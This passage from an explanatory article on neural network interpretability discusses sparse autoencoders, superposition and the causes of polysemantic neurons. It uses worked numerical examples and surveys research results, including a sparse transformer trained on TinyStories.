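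*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Trained and random models often got similar automated scores, although the gap between them was wider in the small models. The paper cites Anthropic's experiment as one in which automated scores did differ between trained and random models, but this is true only of the test with promoted tokens. For a one-layer model, then, a feature's effects on the logits are much better evidence than a high score for explaining its activations.

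In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made parts of the SAE random, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. SAEs whose directions had to stay near random starting points scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. However, each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. Their test on artificial data is more worrying. Three of four SAE designs found only 7–9% of the 3,200 true features, almost all of them among the most common, while still explaining about 71% of the variance in the data. An SAE could therefore miss many of a neuron's rarer meanings.

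Even accurate features may not be the only correct way to divide up a layer. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, and that small dictionaries give a coarser version of it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They found that small dictionaries missed some features entirely and that large ones contained combinations of features, such as an "Einstein" feature, which they could split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

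Other objections concern whether SAEs are useful. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. But in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAE features were worse than a simple linear classifier at detecting harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The team made SAE research a lower priority, though it did not consider SAEs useless.

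Neurons may also be more useful than the early SAE results suggested. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B almost fully account for subject-verb agreement, roughly the same number of units as with SAE features. They found further support in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. This does not show that the neurons are monosemantic, because a test using only simple subject-verb sentences cannot reveal what else they respond to.

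## Why does one neuron serve many features, and can training prevent it?

Superposition is a plausible explanation only if a model can share neurons between features without its predictions getting much worse. An example with invented numbers shows how this can work in a one-layer model. Suppose a layer has four neurons and six features, and each feature activates a different pair of neurons, so every neuron serves three features. Suppose also that each feature predicts a different next token, and each active neuron adds 5 to the logits of the three tokens its features predict.

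If only the feature on neurons 1 and 2 is active, its token gets a logit of 10. Four other tokens get 5 because their features share one of these neurons, and the last token gets 0. Converting these logits to probabilities gives the correct token about 97%. The neurons also raise the logits of unrelated tokens, like "sundae" in the middle of a program, but not by enough to matter much.

Researchers call this unwanted overlap interference, and it gets worse when features occur together. If the feature on neurons 3 and 4 is also active, all six tokens get 10, which doesn't show which two features are present. But two independent features that are each active on 1% of tokens coincide on only one token in 10,000, so sharing neurons does little harm when features are rare.

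Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can find such arrangements. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features x into a shorter list h and then recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In one experiment, networks had to compress five features into two numbers. When the features were always active, the networks kept only the two most important ones. When the features were rarely active, the networks stored more than two, in overlapping directions. This requires the ReLU, which works with a negative b to remove small amounts of interference. Networks without a ReLU never stored more features than there were numbers in h.

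*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works out the trade-off for two features that share a single number. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the network stores h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂ unless both features are active. In that case h is 0 and the network misses both, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only f₁ and always guessing 0 for f₂ gives an error of p. For p = 0.01, sharing reduces the error fifty-fold, from 0.01 to 0.0002.

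The numbers in h have no activation function of their own and can be negative, so they are not quite like neurons in an MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. In gelu-1l, Nanda's SAE found about 6,500 usable features for 2,048 neurons, which fits superposition. But researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary, and feature splitting can inflate the count.

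### Features that don't line up with neurons

Polysemanticity doesn't require a shortage of neurons, as the earlier example with two neurons showed. It doesn't require features to interfere either. If two features have directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular. Adding the two activations recovers the first feature, and subtracting them recovers the second.

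Shi and colleagues treat this as a clean arrangement rotated by 45 degrees, not as superposition. Rotating it back would give each feature its own neuron, which no rotation could do if features outnumbered neurons. The activation function should discourage such rotations because it acts on each neuron separately. This pressure may be weak for rare features, though, because a poor alignment does much of its damage on tokens where both features are present, and such tokens are few when the features are rare.

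Some neurons may only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs with different meanings can share a word. A neuron that activates on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money might just be responding to the word.

### When ambiguity lowers the loss

Bricken and colleagues found another cause while trying to train models without superposition. They encouraged sparse activations, and in the extreme case allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. Such a layer can't represent a feature as a combination of neurons, yet its neurons were still polysemantic.

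Bricken and colleagues explain this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A to D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. The loss is cross-entropy, which is standard for language models and equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token.

Suppose the neuron is on only for A. The model then predicts A's token with certainty a quarter of the time, at a loss of 0. The rest of the time it has to guess among three tokens, at a loss of ln 3. The average is

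(3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82

Now suppose the neuron is on for both A and B. Whether it is on or off, two tokens remain possible, so the loss is always

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions because an on-off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time. The result depends on how common the features are. If A made up half the data and the other three a sixth each, a neuron for A alone would have a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for a neuron for A and B. But most features of real text are much rarer than A is in this example, so a neuron for just one of them would nearly always be off.

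The result also depends on the loss function. With squared error, an even guess among k tokens has a loss of 1 − 1/k. The neuron for A alone then has an average loss of (3/4)(2/3) = 1/2, and the neuron for A and B also has a loss of 1/2, so training favors neither. The number of neurons matters too, because with four neurons each feature could have its own and the loss would be 0. The argument applies when a layer has too few neurons for all the distinctions that would improve its predictions, which is probably true of any small model trained on varied text.

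In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary results, Chen and Olah describe two such neurons from real one-layer models. One, in a model trained to have sparse activations, responded mainly to "it's", "and/", and "many of" or "some of". No other neuron indicated which of these was present. The model still made sensible predictions for each, because the residual stream also carries information about the text directly to the output.

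To block this path, they trained another model in which the MLP layer's output replaced the residual stream. This model performed much worse, and polysemanticity remained even when only one neuron was active. One neuron was weakly active on personal pronouns, where the model predicted words such as "was" and "said", and strongly active on the "m" of "diplomacy", where it predicted "acy".

A single activation x can distinguish even three features in this way. Chen and Olah's example uses the logits x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8:

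| Activation x | Logit for A | Logit for B | Logit for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Each activation level gives a different token the highest logit, and multiplying all the logits by 100 would make the predictions almost certain. This is harder to analyse than superposition because the neuron's meaning depends on how active it is. An SAE represents each feature as a fixed direction, but here both features have the same direction.

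### Collisions at the start of training

Chance can also make neurons polysemantic. Before training, a network's weights are random, so each feature happens to be connected slightly more strongly to one neuron than to the others. Training can amplify this difference until only that neuron represents the feature. If two features start out with the same strongest neuron, both may end up represented by it. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that this can happen even when there are more than enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

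An earlier report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, calculates how often to expect it. With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same strongest neuron, and there are about n²/2 pairs. In half of these collisions, both features push the neuron in the same direction, and training usually separates them. In the other half, one makes it positive and the other negative. The output can then tell them apart, so both remain. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

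n² / 4m

With 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons out of 256, but only 4 out of 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed well with the formula. Preventing collisions by adding neurons takes many neurons, since a few collisions remain until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features.

These networks were much simpler than a language model. Each input contained only one feature, so two features on the same neuron never interfered. Their hidden neurons could also take large negative values, which ReLU and GELU neurons cannot. The experiments show that chance collisions can survive training, but not how many of gelu-1l's polysemantic neurons began this way.

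Changing how neurons are initialised may make them less polysemantic. In the toy models of *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), initialising neurons with a negative bias made them about as monosemantic as the best L1 penalty on activations did, with a lower loss. Another proposal is to split a polysemantic neuron into two slightly different copies, halve their output weights and continue training, in the hope that each copy keeps one feature.

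### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

Bricken and colleagues concluded in 2023 that changing the architecture could not produce a fully monosemantic language model. In October 2026, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, who had also worked on the SAE sanity checks described earlier, reported in *Sparse Transformer* a model that comes much closer than an ordinary transformer.

Their five-layer model was trained on TinyStories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but on every token it keeps only the eight largest activations and sets the others to zero. SoLU, by contrast, only shrinks weaker activations, and a later LayerNorm can restore them. During training, the researchers regularly gave new random weights to neurons that were almost never active.

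To score a neuron, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from its top examples and then used it to classify 20 new examples, ten active and ten inactive. The table gives the average accuracy over 100 random neurons, where guessing would score 0.5:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
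| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | None | 0.565 |

Most of the improvement comes from sparsity, because the dense model of equal width scores only 0.667. This also suggests that extra width alone does not make neurons monosemantic, although a dense model of that width may represent more features. The sparse model needs eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same loss.

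Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific meaning for each, such as loud noises or planning verbs. One neuron responds to the word "lesson" near the end of a story, and even its weak activations fit, on phrases such as "learned that". Another example is less convincing, because the neuron is most active on the colon or dash after phrases like "something they had never seen before", but its weak activations include "it" in "Lily didn't like it".

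The neurons can also be used to explain predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Keeping only 11 of its 40,960 neurons preserves 95% of that probability, while removing those 11 reduces it to a fifth.

### Compressing sparse neurons into dense ones

Anthropic's 2024 update suggested building a monosemantic toy model and compressing it into a smaller one, to see how their weights are related. Korznikov and colleagues did something close to this with the MLP layer in the middle of their model. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to produce the same outputs as the original layer from the same inputs, a procedure called distillation. The copy was fairly good, with a normalised squared error of 0.078, where 0 would be perfect.

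For each sparse neuron, they measured the average activation of each dense neuron while the sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a dense neuron's total. The second figure mostly follows from the first, because there are eight sparse neurons for every dense one. If each sparse neuron maps to 20 dense neurons, each dense neuron should receive input from an average of 20 × 8 = 160 sparse neurons. The more informative result is that a sparse neuron maps to only about 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons, far fewer than in a random baseline.

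Dense neuron 310 shows what this mixing looks like. Its four most influential sparse neurons respond to different words and promote different continuations:

- "own", followed by parts of the body
- "they", followed by verbs
- "together", followed by "again" or "in"
- "upon", followed by expressions of time, as in "Once upon a time"

It would be difficult to find one property that covers these four cases and little else. But a typical dense neuron doesn't necessarily have 150 unrelated meanings, because sparse neurons that are often active together tend to map to the same dense neurons. The dense neurons' weights also resemble weighted averages of their sources' weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

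This is good evidence that compression can make neurons polysemantic, and it comes from features learned from real text instead of artificial ones. Squared error did not favour either arrangement in the one-neuron example, so the preference for ambiguity under cross-entropy is probably not the cause here. A dense copy with 8,192 neurons would be a useful control. If its neurons were just as polysemantic, compression could not be the whole explanation.

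The distillation experiment can't show how ordinary models become polysemantic. gelu-1l learned to predict tokens from scratch rather than being compressed from a sparse model. Its training loss can favour ambiguous neurons, and chance collisions may also have contributed. Distillation also starts with features the sparse model has already learned, whereas an ordinary model has to learn its features and their arrangement at the same time.

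### Testing SAEs against known neurons

The sparse model can also be used to test SAEs, because its MLP output on any token is a sum of at most eight known vectors. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on these outputs and compared it with a transcoder. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a transcoder as a wide, sparse approximation of an MLP layer. It predicts the layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the output from the output itself.

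The SAE and the transcoder each had 8,192 features and allowed eight to be active, matching the layer. The researchers compared each neuron's true output vector with the most similar learned vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.465 for the SAE (an angle of about 62 degrees) and 0.709 for the transcoder (about 45 degrees). Random vectors would score about 0.24, so the SAE had learned something, but most of its directions were far from the true ones. It still rebuilt the outputs with a normalised error of only 0.038. The transcoder's error was 0.01, and it also did better with other sparsity levels and designs.

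This is a serious result for SAEs because the data had exactly the structure they assume. It doesn't directly test the SAE for gelu-1l, which reconstructs the neurons' activations rather than the layer's output. A transcoder could not simply replace that SAE, because it bypasses the original neurons. It might give a better list of the features the layer computes, but someone studying a polysemantic neuron would still have to work out which of them the neuron contributes to.

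### Does the sparse model contradict Anthropic's conclusion?

The two results are compatible. Bricken and colleagues ruled out only *fully* monosemantic language models, and a score of 0.866 means that about one classification in eight was wrong. Some of these errors may come from poor descriptions, but even a perfect score would not prove that a neuron is monosemantic, because GPT-4o-mini could describe the earlier neuron as active on "it's", "and/" and "many of", and classify new examples correctly. The test also selects active examples in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires, so it gives little weight to rare meanings at low activations.

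Width and training data probably explain much of the remaining difference. The sparse model has 16 times as many neurons in each layer as Bricken and colleagues' main model, and it was trained only on simple children's stories instead of the varied text of the Pile. It therefore has far more neurons per feature, which weakens the pressure to represent several features with one neuron.

One of the models that Korznikov and colleagues released allows a partial test of whether a shortage of neurons causes polysemanticity even under strict sparsity. It has only 256 neurons per layer but the same limit of eight active ones, so it should score well below 0.866 if the shortage is a cause. A wide sparse model trained on gelu-1l's mixture of web text and Python code would be a better test of whether the result extends beyond children's stories.

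Another approach makes the weights sparse instead of the activations, so that each neuron has only a few connections. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mechanisms in such models are often simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard. This approach also requires training a new model, so it can't explain the polysemantic neurons in an existing one such as gelu-1l.
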